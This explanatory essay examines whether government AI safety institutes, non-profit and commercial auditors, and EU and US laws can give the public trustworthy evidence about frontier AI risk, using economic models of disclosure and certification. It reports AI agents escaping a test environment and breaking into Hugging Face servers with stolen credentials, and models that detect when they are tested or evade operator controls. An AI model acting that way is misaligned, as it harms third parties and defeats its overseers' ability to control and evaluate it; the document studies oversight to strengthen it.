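# Government AI safety institutes and vetted auditors as stand-ins for public scrutiny

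## Who holds the evidence about AI risk, and who might report on it

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Governments, outside researchers and some of the companies' own staff worry that these models could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, or could act against the wishes of the people running them. How serious these dangers are depends on what each model can do, how it behaves when it seems to be unobserved, and how well its safeguards hold. The companies gather most of the evidence on these questions and publish only some of it.

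Since 2023 the British and American governments have set up testing centres, and non-profit groups and consultancies now examine models, records and safety claims, usually at a developer's invitation. An intermediary is an organisation that examines such material on the public's behalf and reports on it. Investors rely on a similar arrangement when they trust an accountant who has seen a company's books. It is much less clear that AI intermediaries can give outsiders reason to believe claims they cannot check.

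### What developers keep to themselves

Private evidence means the test results, logs, incident records and internal analyses that only the developer of an AI system holds. Test results are the most familiar kind. Before a release, the developer's staff use questions and staged tasks to check whether a model can, for instance, help with hacking, and whether it lies or does things nobody asked for. The UK government observed in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, and that nobody outside could verify the results. Outsiders have since run their own tests on unreleased models, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, whether the result carries over to other settings, or whether the company softened or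 withheld bad findings. Withheld findings are a particular problem because readers cannot tell that they are missing.

Developers also use their new models for their own work, often long before anyone else can. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst dangers may arise in this period, when a model with the wrong aims might start running unsupervised inside the company or try to corrupt the training of its successor. Outside testers have usually seen only the final checkpoint (a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training), shortly before release. Apollo Research gave a recent example of a problem that such testing misses. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that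 hosts AI models. The trouble arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final checkpoint could have caught it. Apollo Research works as an outside evaluator and stands to gain from deeper access, but its point about timing does not depend on its motives.

The material OpenAI offered in November 2026, when it agreed to let outsiders assess one of its largest training runs, gives a fair idea of what records a developer holds. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's list: checkpoints from the run, transcripts of the model's attempts at tasks in training and testing, and the output of the monitoring systems that look for misbehaviour. Developers' files also contain notes on what went wrong during an incident and what the staff did about it.

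Developers have reasons for holding all this back, some of them good. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of the information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, added a safety argument in a post reprinted by ETV Bharat in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what was speeding up the company's research would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. He may well be right. But a person with knowledge of past dealings with the developers told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. Someone who sees only that a document leaves something out cannot tell whether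 the company withheld it to protect a trade secret, prevent harm or protect its reputation.

### What an outsider can find out unaided

Evidence about a model's risks ordinarily starts with the system card, a report that the developer publishes alongside a new model and that usually mentions test results. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (NPR, 2026) reports that details of how the company reached those results can be scant. The developer chooses the tests, runs them, and writes them up. A system card can still be honest and useful, and developers do use them to disclose embarrassing behaviour, but a reader cannot tell from the card alone whether it is candid or selective.

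A second source of evidence is the released product, which researchers can study for as long as they like. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments rest on public information and publicly available products. But researchers can study only the version that the developer was willing to release. Developers often train models to refuse dangerous requests from the general public, so a researcher who gets a refusal learns that a safeguard worked on that occasion, but not what the model could do without it or what an earlier version did inside the company.

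Leaks and whistleblowers can reveal more of what happens inside AI companies, but the people involved risk losing their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Outsiders cannot determine which account is true. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Wang concluded that employees who work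 closely with outside safety groups could be next. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the firings give employees a new reason to hesitate before talking to outsiders.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how they manage serious risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as trusting companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies powers to check. The report says California still needs to strengthen its capacity for assessment, so for now the arrangement relies more on trust than on verification.

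Anyone can learn a good deal about what a released AI model does in ordinary use, but outsiders need someone on the inside to learn about unreleased models, internal safeguards and incidents that the developer has not disclosed. In September 2026, a group of advocacy organisations told the US Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what AI models can do, in a letter from the lobby group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). That claim is too strong for released models, but it is much closer to the truth for the matters that outsiders cannot observe.

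### The bodies that might report

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the oldest of the government bodies. The British government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its founding document tasked it with testing advanced AI systems, doing basic research on safety, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The tests were to cover whether AI systems could help with weapons and cyberattacks, as well as harm to society, weak safeguards, and loss of human control. The government argued that the state has to do some of this work because tests touching on national security require very sensitive knowledge. The institute is not a regulator and relies on developers' cooperation. Its published record is the fullest of any government body in the field.

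Its smaller American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, has changed its name twice. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The latest change follows an executive order that tells federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as ExecutiveGov explains in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The centre tests models and issues voluntary guidance, including ten practices for handling incidents in which an agent gets around its operator's controls. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the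 Associated Press's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

The most prominent non-profit auditor is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), of Berkeley, California. It is funded by donations and does not take payment from developers for its work, though they give it free access to their models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, a large sum compared with CAISI's budget. After early trials with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, METR cautioned that nobody should regard it as having audited either model, because it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and had lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. Its recent work goes much deeper. Other non-profits with narrower specialities include SecureBio, which tests what models know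 about biology, and Transluce, a research laboratory.

Commercial firms became involved later. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an auditor whose staff work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, and NPR noted that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Scale AI writes tests for CAISI. The first is a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale AI tested about 30 leading models on it and found that they usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

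None of these bodies certifies a model as safe. When it set up AISI, the British government said the institute would not designate any system "safe" and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Certification is also technically difficult, because a test records what a model did in one setting. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR how hard it is to know whether the result means much in other settings. Developers also keep changing their systems, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit can rule out. They consider the top two unachievable at present, including the level at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

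### What an intermediary has to get right

The public can learn from an intermediary, such as a safety institute or an auditor, only if the intermediary obtains the evidence, understands it, is free to publish its findings, and gives readers good reason to believe them. For example, an auditor who has read all the evidence but may not publish any findings leaves the public no better informed.

For METR's November 2026 report on the pace of research at Anthropic, Anthropic let METR interview its staff and gave it about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, according to Scripps News, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR called the access unprecedented, and it had that access because Anthropic chose to give it. Evaluators can get less time when the developer is in a hurry. OpenAI offered SecureBio five business days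 with its Astra model before release, and SecureBio got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

METR then had to interpret what it saw. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it attributed much of the gain to AI itself, though it acknowledged uncertainty and some disagreement within its team. Other evidence is harder to interpret. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below a human's. Some models also now seem to detect when they are being tested. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that the company is losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where they believe nobody is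 watching. The people best able to understand the evidence tend to have worked alongside the developers, as Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR.

The Anthropic review lost most at publication, where Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the speed-up. McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. Such redactions are common. Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

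So the reader has a headline figure without the working behind it. METR takes no fee, and McCandlish said it had complete independence in reaching its conclusions. But METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with developers, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with developers' staff. Anthropic's willingness to see the figure published is hard to interpret, because the number is alarming but also flattering for a company that was then preparing to sell shares to the public. A good reputation helps, but a better reason to believe the figure would be knowing that METR would have published a worse finding had the evidence been worse. That is very difficult to establish from outside, and trusting the report without such a reason is also a failure, even when the report happens to be true.

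### Four views of whether it can work

People who follow these arrangements hold four broad views of them, and some hold more than one. The most hopeful view is that skilled intermediaries can inform the public without giving away secrets. The British government took this view in 2023 when it proposed AISI as a "trusted intermediary" between companies and everyone else. Brundage and colleagues extend the idea to private auditors, who would examine confidential material, give the full report to company boards and sometimes regulators, and publish a summarised or redacted version. Companies already show sensitive files to financial auditors, prospective buyers and product-testing laboratories on controlled terms, and these researchers see no reason why AI could not be handled the same way.

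Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, is more suspicious. She told Reuters that developers control the access evaluators depend on, and that evaluators "know that it comes at a cost". *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site, and that OpenAI can choose which employees some of its four new assessors may speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. On this view, the danger is that the word "independent" falsely reassures the public.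 OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Others want legislation. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with four colleagues. According to Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require developers to undergo independent audits, publish information about their models and report serious incidents, with duties scaled to the developer's size. One co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, said of a recent escape by an AI system that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The advocacy groups that wrote to the Senate argued that voluntary audits reach only as far as the companies allow. Unlike the sponsors, they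 want to keep stricter state rules, which the bill would replace with a single national standard. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that a top OpenAI executive supported compulsory outside reviews. LegiScan's entry on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill was referred to committee on the day it was introduced.

The last view is that a government should not do the job alone, because it has its own motives. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the White House had asked officials at the American centre to report to it informally. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) adds that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry, though others thought that closeness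 to the president could bring it more money and prominence. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reports that the administration has also declined to give key documents about its voluntary testing scheme to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) asks for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith". Fathom, a non-profit that promotes outside verification of AI, wants "a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers", so that the public would not depend on a single office that might stay silent or make mistakes. Competition could also let developers shop around for a lenient auditor, and Brundage and colleagues ask for standard terms to prevent this.

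## What economic theory says about trusting a certifier

Since about 1980, economists have studied how much a person can learn from someone who knows more and cares what that person concludes. Their models concern salesmen, prosecutors and credit rating agencies, and leave out much of what makes AI hard to test. But the assumptions are explicit, so one can check whether developers, institutes and auditors meet them, and often they do not.

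### When silence gives a seller away

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analysed a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product. He can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the law forbids it or because the buyer can try the product. He always wants to sell more, and the buyer knows this. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium, when neither side could gain by changing its own behaviour, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer.

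Suppose a product comes in four equally common grades, from 1 to 4. If no seller disclosed a grade, buyers would assume the average, 2.5, so sellers of 3s and 4s would gain by proving theirs. Buyers would then know that a silent seller had a 1 or a 2 and would assume 1.5, so sellers of 2s would gain by disclosing too. Only sellers of 1s would stay silent, and buyers would be right to assume that a silent seller had the lowest grade.

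If AI developers were in this position, the public would hardly need intermediaries, because a developer that published nothing about its hacking tests would look as bad as one that published terrible results, and so might as well publish. But Milgrom's result requires, as he pointed out, that the buyer can check even the claim "I have reported everything I know", and outsiders cannot check this because they do not know how many tests a developer ran. A system card with twelve reassuring results looks the same whether the staff ran twelve tests or forty. Milgrom suggested treating the amount of data as uncertain, but did not pursue the idea.

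Developers may also stay silent about their AI for innocent reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping information from attackers. If some developers with good results do this, a developer with bad results can hide among them. Scepticism also has to hurt a silent developer to push it to disclose. A sceptical buyer can refuse to buy, but someone worried about an unreleased model running inside a company can't apply pressure that way.

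Milgrom's second version is closer to a system card. The buyer has time for only a few of the salesman's observations, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer corrects for this because he knows how many observations there were and assumes that the unreported ones are no better than the worst one he saw. A reader of a system card who does not know the total cannot make that correction.

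It also matters who asks for the certificate. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, note that a missing certificate counts against a product only when it was up to the seller to seek one. Auditors mostly work at a developer's invitation, so a developer that never invites one gives the public some grounds for suspicion. But an institute that chooses which models to test may skip one because its staff were busy. The British and American institutes fall between these cases because they need the developer's cooperation. When they have not tested a model, an outsider may not know whether the developer refused or the institute never asked.

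### What an intermediary's silence is worth

An intermediary with full access could confirm that the developer has left out nothing important, which is the assurance Milgrom's buyer needs. More often, the public knows only that some competent body looked at a model and announced no problem, which leaves open how reassuring that announcement should be.

Let *p* be the chance, before anyone looks, that the model has a serious problem. The intermediary sees a share *a* of the relevant evidence, recognises a problem in what it sees with probability *r*, and publishes a share *u* of what it finds. It never raises a false alarm. The chance that it reports a real problem is then

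*q* = *a* × *r* × *u*

and, by Bayes' rule, the chance of a problem after silence is

*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

Suppose a model has a 20% prior chance of a serious problem, and an intermediary sees 60% of the evidence, recognises a problem 80% of the time and publishes half of what it finds. It would report a real problem only 24% of the time. Out of 10,000 such models, 2,000 would have a serious problem, and the intermediary would report 480 of them. It would say nothing about the other 1,520 or the 8,000 sound models, so about 16% of the models it was silent on would have a serious problem. Its silence would therefore lower the estimate by only four percentage points. With 95% at each step, it would miss only about 285 of the 2,000, and its silence would lower the estimate to about 3.4%.

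| Intermediary | Chance of reporting a real problem | Public's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Sees 60%, recognises 80%, publishes 50% | 24% | 16.0% |
| Same, but recognises every problem it sees | 30% | 14.9% |
| Same, but sees all the evidence | 40% | 13.0% |
| Same, but publishes everything it finds | 48% | 11.5% |
| 95% at each step | 86% | 3.4% |

Because the rates multiply, the lowest one matters most, and here that is publication. Even an intermediary that saw everything and recognised every problem would leave the estimate at about 11% if it published only half of them. These numbers are invented, and for a tester with four days and one version of the model, access or recognition may well be the weakest step.

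The 60% figure also depends on the generous assumption that the missing evidence is no more likely to contain the problem than the rest. A developer that chooses what to withhold may withhold the part that contains the problem, and then the true figure is lower.

So far the intermediary has published only bad news. Suppose instead that it publishes every result unless a confidentiality clause blocks the report, and that the clause blocks half of all reports regardless of what they found. Silence is then equally likely whether or not there is a problem, so the estimate stays at 20%. If the intermediary instead publishes every clean result and the developer can block only the bad ones, silence means that the intermediary found a problem, and the estimate should rise to 100%.

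An outsider who does not know the publication policy sees nothing in all three cases, which is why an unexplained silence is such weak evidence. Under either of the last two policies, an explicit statement that the intermediary had looked and found no serious problem would lower the estimate to 11.5%, provided the intermediary does not lie.

### Designing a test to persuade

An auditor usually sees only the evidence that the developer has agreed to share, and whoever sets the scope of an investigation has considerable power over its effect. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants the correct verdict. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but must by law report its full outcome.

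With no investigation the judge always acquits, because innocence is more likely. A perfect investigation would convict the guilty 30% and nobody else. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt in three out of seven cases when he is innocent. It then points to guilt with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

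The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent. Half of those she convicts are guilty (0.3 out of 0.6), which is just enough for her to convict. She knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and he has not lied to her.

A developer can be in the same position as the prosecutor. Suppose there is a 30% chance that its new model is safe enough to release, and the public will accept release if the model is at least as likely to be safe as not. A complete audit would clear the model 30% of the time. The developer could instead agree to a scope that safe models always pass and unsafe ones pass three times in seven, say by leaving out the long tasks where unsafe behavior tends to appear. Even if the auditor is honest and publishes everything, this audit would clear the model 60% of the time, and half of the models it cleared would be unsafe.

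A more demanding public limits the damage. The highest pass rate the developer can achieve is the prior probability that a model is safe divided by the confidence people require. If they require 90% confidence, the rate falls from 60% to about 33%, slightly more than a complete audit would give. One unsafe model in 21 then passes.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's model assumes that the designer cannot hide or distort the result and that the listener knows the design. They think this is reasonable where rules or publicity enforce it, as with clinical trials that researchers must register before enrolling patients. They also show that no other form of communication with a rational listener could gain the designer more than in their model. But real readers may mistake a narrow audit for a broad one, and then that limit no longer applies. The prosecutor in their example also starts out no better informed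 than the judge, whereas a developer that has already run its own tests may know exactly which areas to keep the auditor away from.

The example fits auditors best because they negotiate their scope with the developer. An institute that writes its own tests takes away some of the developer's control, but if access is voluntary, the developer still decides which version of the model the institute gets and for how long.

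### Messages that nobody can check

Sometimes the public cannot check any part of a report. A government may say that its experts tested a model and that the results were satisfactory, and keep the tests secret. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied this situation, in which an informed sender can say anything at no cost and a listener then acts on it. They found that when the two sides' interests differ somewhat, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls into. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the published proof that such equilibria exist, and corrected them. The theorem stands.)

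Suppose the risk from a model lies between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely, and the public wants to respond in exact proportion to it. An institute knows the level but prefers a response 0.1 lower than the facts warrant, perhaps because its ministers fear scaring off investors. The institute cannot credibly give a precise figure. If people took its figures at face value, it would understate the risk, people would learn to add the difference back, and the figures would become meaningless.

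The institute can still credibly send two messages, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7". The public responds to the lower message at 0.35 and to the higher one at 0.85, the middle of each range. If the true risk is exactly 0.7, the institute would like a response of 0.6, which is equally far from 0.35 and 0.85, so it is indifferent between the messages. It prefers the lower message when the risk is below 0.7 and the higher one when the risk is above 0.7, so it tells the truth.

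If the gap between what the two sides want were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the institute could credibly use as many as seven grades. If the gap were 0.25 or more, nothing the institute said would carry any information. Crawford and Sobel proved the general result that communication can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things.

Vague official language may therefore be the most that a body whose interests differ slightly from the public's can credibly convey, and it need not be a sign of dishonesty or secrets. The model fits institutes whose tests are secret, and it applies equally to an auditor that may publish its conclusions but none of the evidence. Most real bodies are less free to lie than the model assumes, because a leak or a parliamentary inquiry might expose them. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers this intermediate case, in which senders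 can lie but are penalized for it.

### Why a certifier may choose to reveal little

Even a certifier that never lies can have a commercial reason to disclose very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) considers a monopoly certifier that learns what sellers know and chooses how much to tell buyers. In a range of settings, the certifier's best choice is to reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimum standard, and it can still capture much of the value of the trade.

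Suppose product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay whatever quality they expect, and the certifier sells a stamp to anyone who applies. Buyers expect 50 from a stamped product and assume the worst of an unstamped one, since its seller could easily have bought a stamp. Every seller will therefore pay up to 50 for a stamp that carries no information. If the certifier published exact scores instead, the weaker sellers would not apply. Its most profitable fee would be 25, which only the upper half would pay, earning it an average of 12.5 across all sellers. If some products did actual harm, the certifier would earn more by turning those away, which explains the minimum standard.

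DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) reached a similar result by a different method in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*. When sellers choose the test, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, and a planner acting for society could improve outcomes by raising the passing standard. Harbaugh and Rasmusen note in *Coarse Grades* that pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, an American product-testing company, typically keep the exact test results confidential.

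Certifiers may have good reason to publish coarse labels instead of detailed results. The American government's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance uses little energy, while its compulsory EnergyGuide label gives exact consumption. A voluntary scheme that published every score might lose the firms with mediocre ones. Similarly, an AI developer might let an auditor in if the public will see only a summary, but refuse if the full results will be published. Coarse reporting can also help keep the certifier honest, since producers have no reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing, as *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) observes. But the same paper notes that when producers can choose how much to invest in quality, they need some disclosure to make the investment worthwhile, and a stamp that every developer can get does not reward any of them for making a model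 safer.

Lizzeri's result applies most directly to commercial auditors that charge developers. It applies less well to METR, which takes no fee, or to a publicly funded institute. These bodies may still offer vaguer reports in exchange for access rather than money.

### When the inspector and the inspected agree

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, working paper 1985, journal version 1986) models a principal who hires a supervisor to watch an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the agent would like to hide, and the two of them can gain at the principal's expense by hiding it and sharing the benefit. Tirole argued that such collusion can greatly reduce both the supervisor's effort and the information that reaches the principal.

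Suppose the agent gains *G* if a finding is hidden, and the supervisor would receive favours or future work worth a fraction *k* of that gain. The supervisor will report the finding only if they would lose more than *kG* by hiding it. The principal can therefore encourage reporting by raising the penalty for concealment, rewarding disclosure, or making favours harder to pass along, for example by restricting the supervisor's staff from taking jobs with the agent.

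Continued access, free computing and the prospect of a job can all serve as bribes, and in AI *G* may be enormous, since a bad finding could delay a product worth billions. The larger difficulty is that the principal in Tirole's model employs the supervisor and sets the terms, whereas the public has no contract with METR or Faculty and cannot reward or punish either directly. A government can reward or punish an institute's staff, but the model also assumes that the principal wants to hear the truth, and a government may not.

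Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish an agreement to misreport what the supervisor found from an agreement that the supervisor won't look. The second is more worrying for AI audits because it leaves no false statement behind. A narrow scope or a short visit can come from such an agreement or just from a tight schedule, and an outsider will struggle to tell which.

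### Reputation, and shopping for a verdict

Certifiers usually answer these worries by pointing to their reputations. A lenient report might win an auditor more work, but being found out would ruin the auditor. Suppose leniency brings in business worth 5, the chance of exposure is one in five, and exposure would destroy other business worth 100. The expected loss is 20, so the auditor earns more by being honest. If the other business is worth only 10, the expected loss is 2, and the auditor earns more by being lenient.

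Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, built a full model along these lines for credit rating agencies, which were accused of being too lax about the mortgage products behind the 2008 financial crisis. They found that reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings every time. In support, they show that the three main agencies gave their top rating to a growing share of subprime mortgage securities over the previous eight years. They propose a "platform-pays" model, under which agencies would no longer depend directly on the firms they rate.

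An AI auditor that takes no fees still depends on access, much as a paid certifier depends on income, and only a handful of developers can grant it. Even a well-funded non-profit therefore depends heavily on the firms it examines. An auditor's mistakes are also less likely to be exposed than a credit rater's, because a bad loan eventually defaults. A dangerous ability that an auditor missed might never surface, or might surface in a later model, where nobody would blame the earlier audit.

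Not everyone accepts such a pessimistic view of ratings. Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, argue that reputation does keep ratings sound in equilibrium, although some distortion always remains because those who buy ratings need not reveal them. They blame distorted ratings on regulators' reliance on them and on rules that tie the capital a bank must hold to the riskiness of its assets. On the other side, VoxEU's *Do reputational concerns lead to reliable ratings* argues that caring about one's reputation is different from caring about being reliable. An auditor whose private evidence contradicts what everyone believes may prefer to go along with the consensus, since being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong in company. (Measured effects of who pays an auditor come later, in the section on experiments and other industries.)

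Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, which supports the case for a market of independent verifiers. But the result may be very different if the seller can collect several verdicts and publish only the best. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled this as ratings shopping. Every agency in their model is honest, but the agencies' ratings of a complex product differ, so the issuer gains by requesting several, and it gains more as the product becomes more complex.

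Suppose a model has a serious problem, and each honest auditor has a one in three chance of missing it. A developer that hires one auditor gets a clean report a third of the time. If it quietly hires three and publishes any clean report it gets, its chance of getting at least one rises to about 70%. A reader who initially put the risk of a serious problem at 20%, and who believes there was only one audit, will lower that estimate to about 8% after seeing a clean report, when the right figure is 15%.

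More auditors would help if they published independently, but much less if they all worked under the same restrictions. If they can all see only the same 60% of the evidence, their silence cannot lower a 20% estimate of a problem below about 9%, no matter how many of them look or how freely they publish. Drug researchers register trials in advance, which suggests a remedy for developers who shop for a favorable audit. If developers had to announce every audit before it began, outsiders could count the reports that never appeared and would hold each missing one against the developer, much as Milgrom described.

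## What laws let overseers demand and disclose

An outside examiner who works by invitation sees only what the developer offers. Legislators can change that by making it illegal for the developer to refuse access, or by letting someone else choose the examiner. They can also decide what the public gets to read and what the developer may withhold.

The European Union has gone furthest on access. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and places extra duties on developers of the most capable ones because it treats those models as posing "systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules through its AI Office. The Commission's powers to test models and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

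US states have legislated before Congress. California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still in committee and will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it is passed first.

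### Who can insist on access

Under *Article 91*, the Commission can require a developer to provide documents or any other information it needs to check compliance with the Act. If that information is not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself under *Article 92*. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states, but it does not need the developer's consent.

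The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let the Commission ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behavior) and the computers that host it. The Commission can ask for any level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. Without that rule, a developer could collect the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

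METR and the British institute cannot compel developers to provide access or information, though there are proposals in Britain for compulsory testing. Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives access to a model, but staff messages and notes about an incident would have to be requested under Article 91, which leaves the developer to search its own files. The main check on that search is the threat of a fine. Under Article 101, a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses access, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

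A bad test result can also keep a model off the market. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern, the Commission can request safeguards under *Article 93* and, where necessary, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can block a release before opening formal proceedings if the developer appears to have breached the Act. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission may make them binding and close the case, which could happen before anyone outside learns what the testers found.

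The Act's duties apply to developers that put models on the European market. It is much less certain that they apply to a model that runs only inside an American company, although some of the worst dangers may arise there. SB 53 partly covers this gap. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But SB 53 gives California's officials no power to test a model, so they learn only what the developer looked for and wrote down. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

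### Who picks the examiner

The European Commission chooses its own outside experts. It can invite applications, keep a standing list or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must weigh any ownership, management, staff or resources that an expert shares with a developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. Accenture's deal to promote Anthropic's products would count against Faculty, its AI business, as a candidate to examine Claude. The free computing that METR gets from developers might count as shared resources. A strict reading of these criteria would leave few experienced candidates. A developer can object to an appointment but cannot veto it.

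The European Commission published a Code of Practice in 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may comply by other means, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expects those that sign to have less paperwork and more legal certainty. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

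*Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), another publication by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, summarizes the Code's provisions on outside testing. A developer that signs the Code must have qualified independent evaluators assess its model for systemic risk, unless the model is already proven to be comparably safe or the developer has made reasonable efforts and could not find an evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal because the field has so few evaluators.

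The Code also calls for suitable access, and the summary gives examples, such as the model's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before it answers), its internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. A tester with all of these could learn far more than one who can only send questions to the finished product. But because these are only examples and the Code does not define what access is "appropriate" in practice, a developer could offer a few days with the final version and argue that it had complied.

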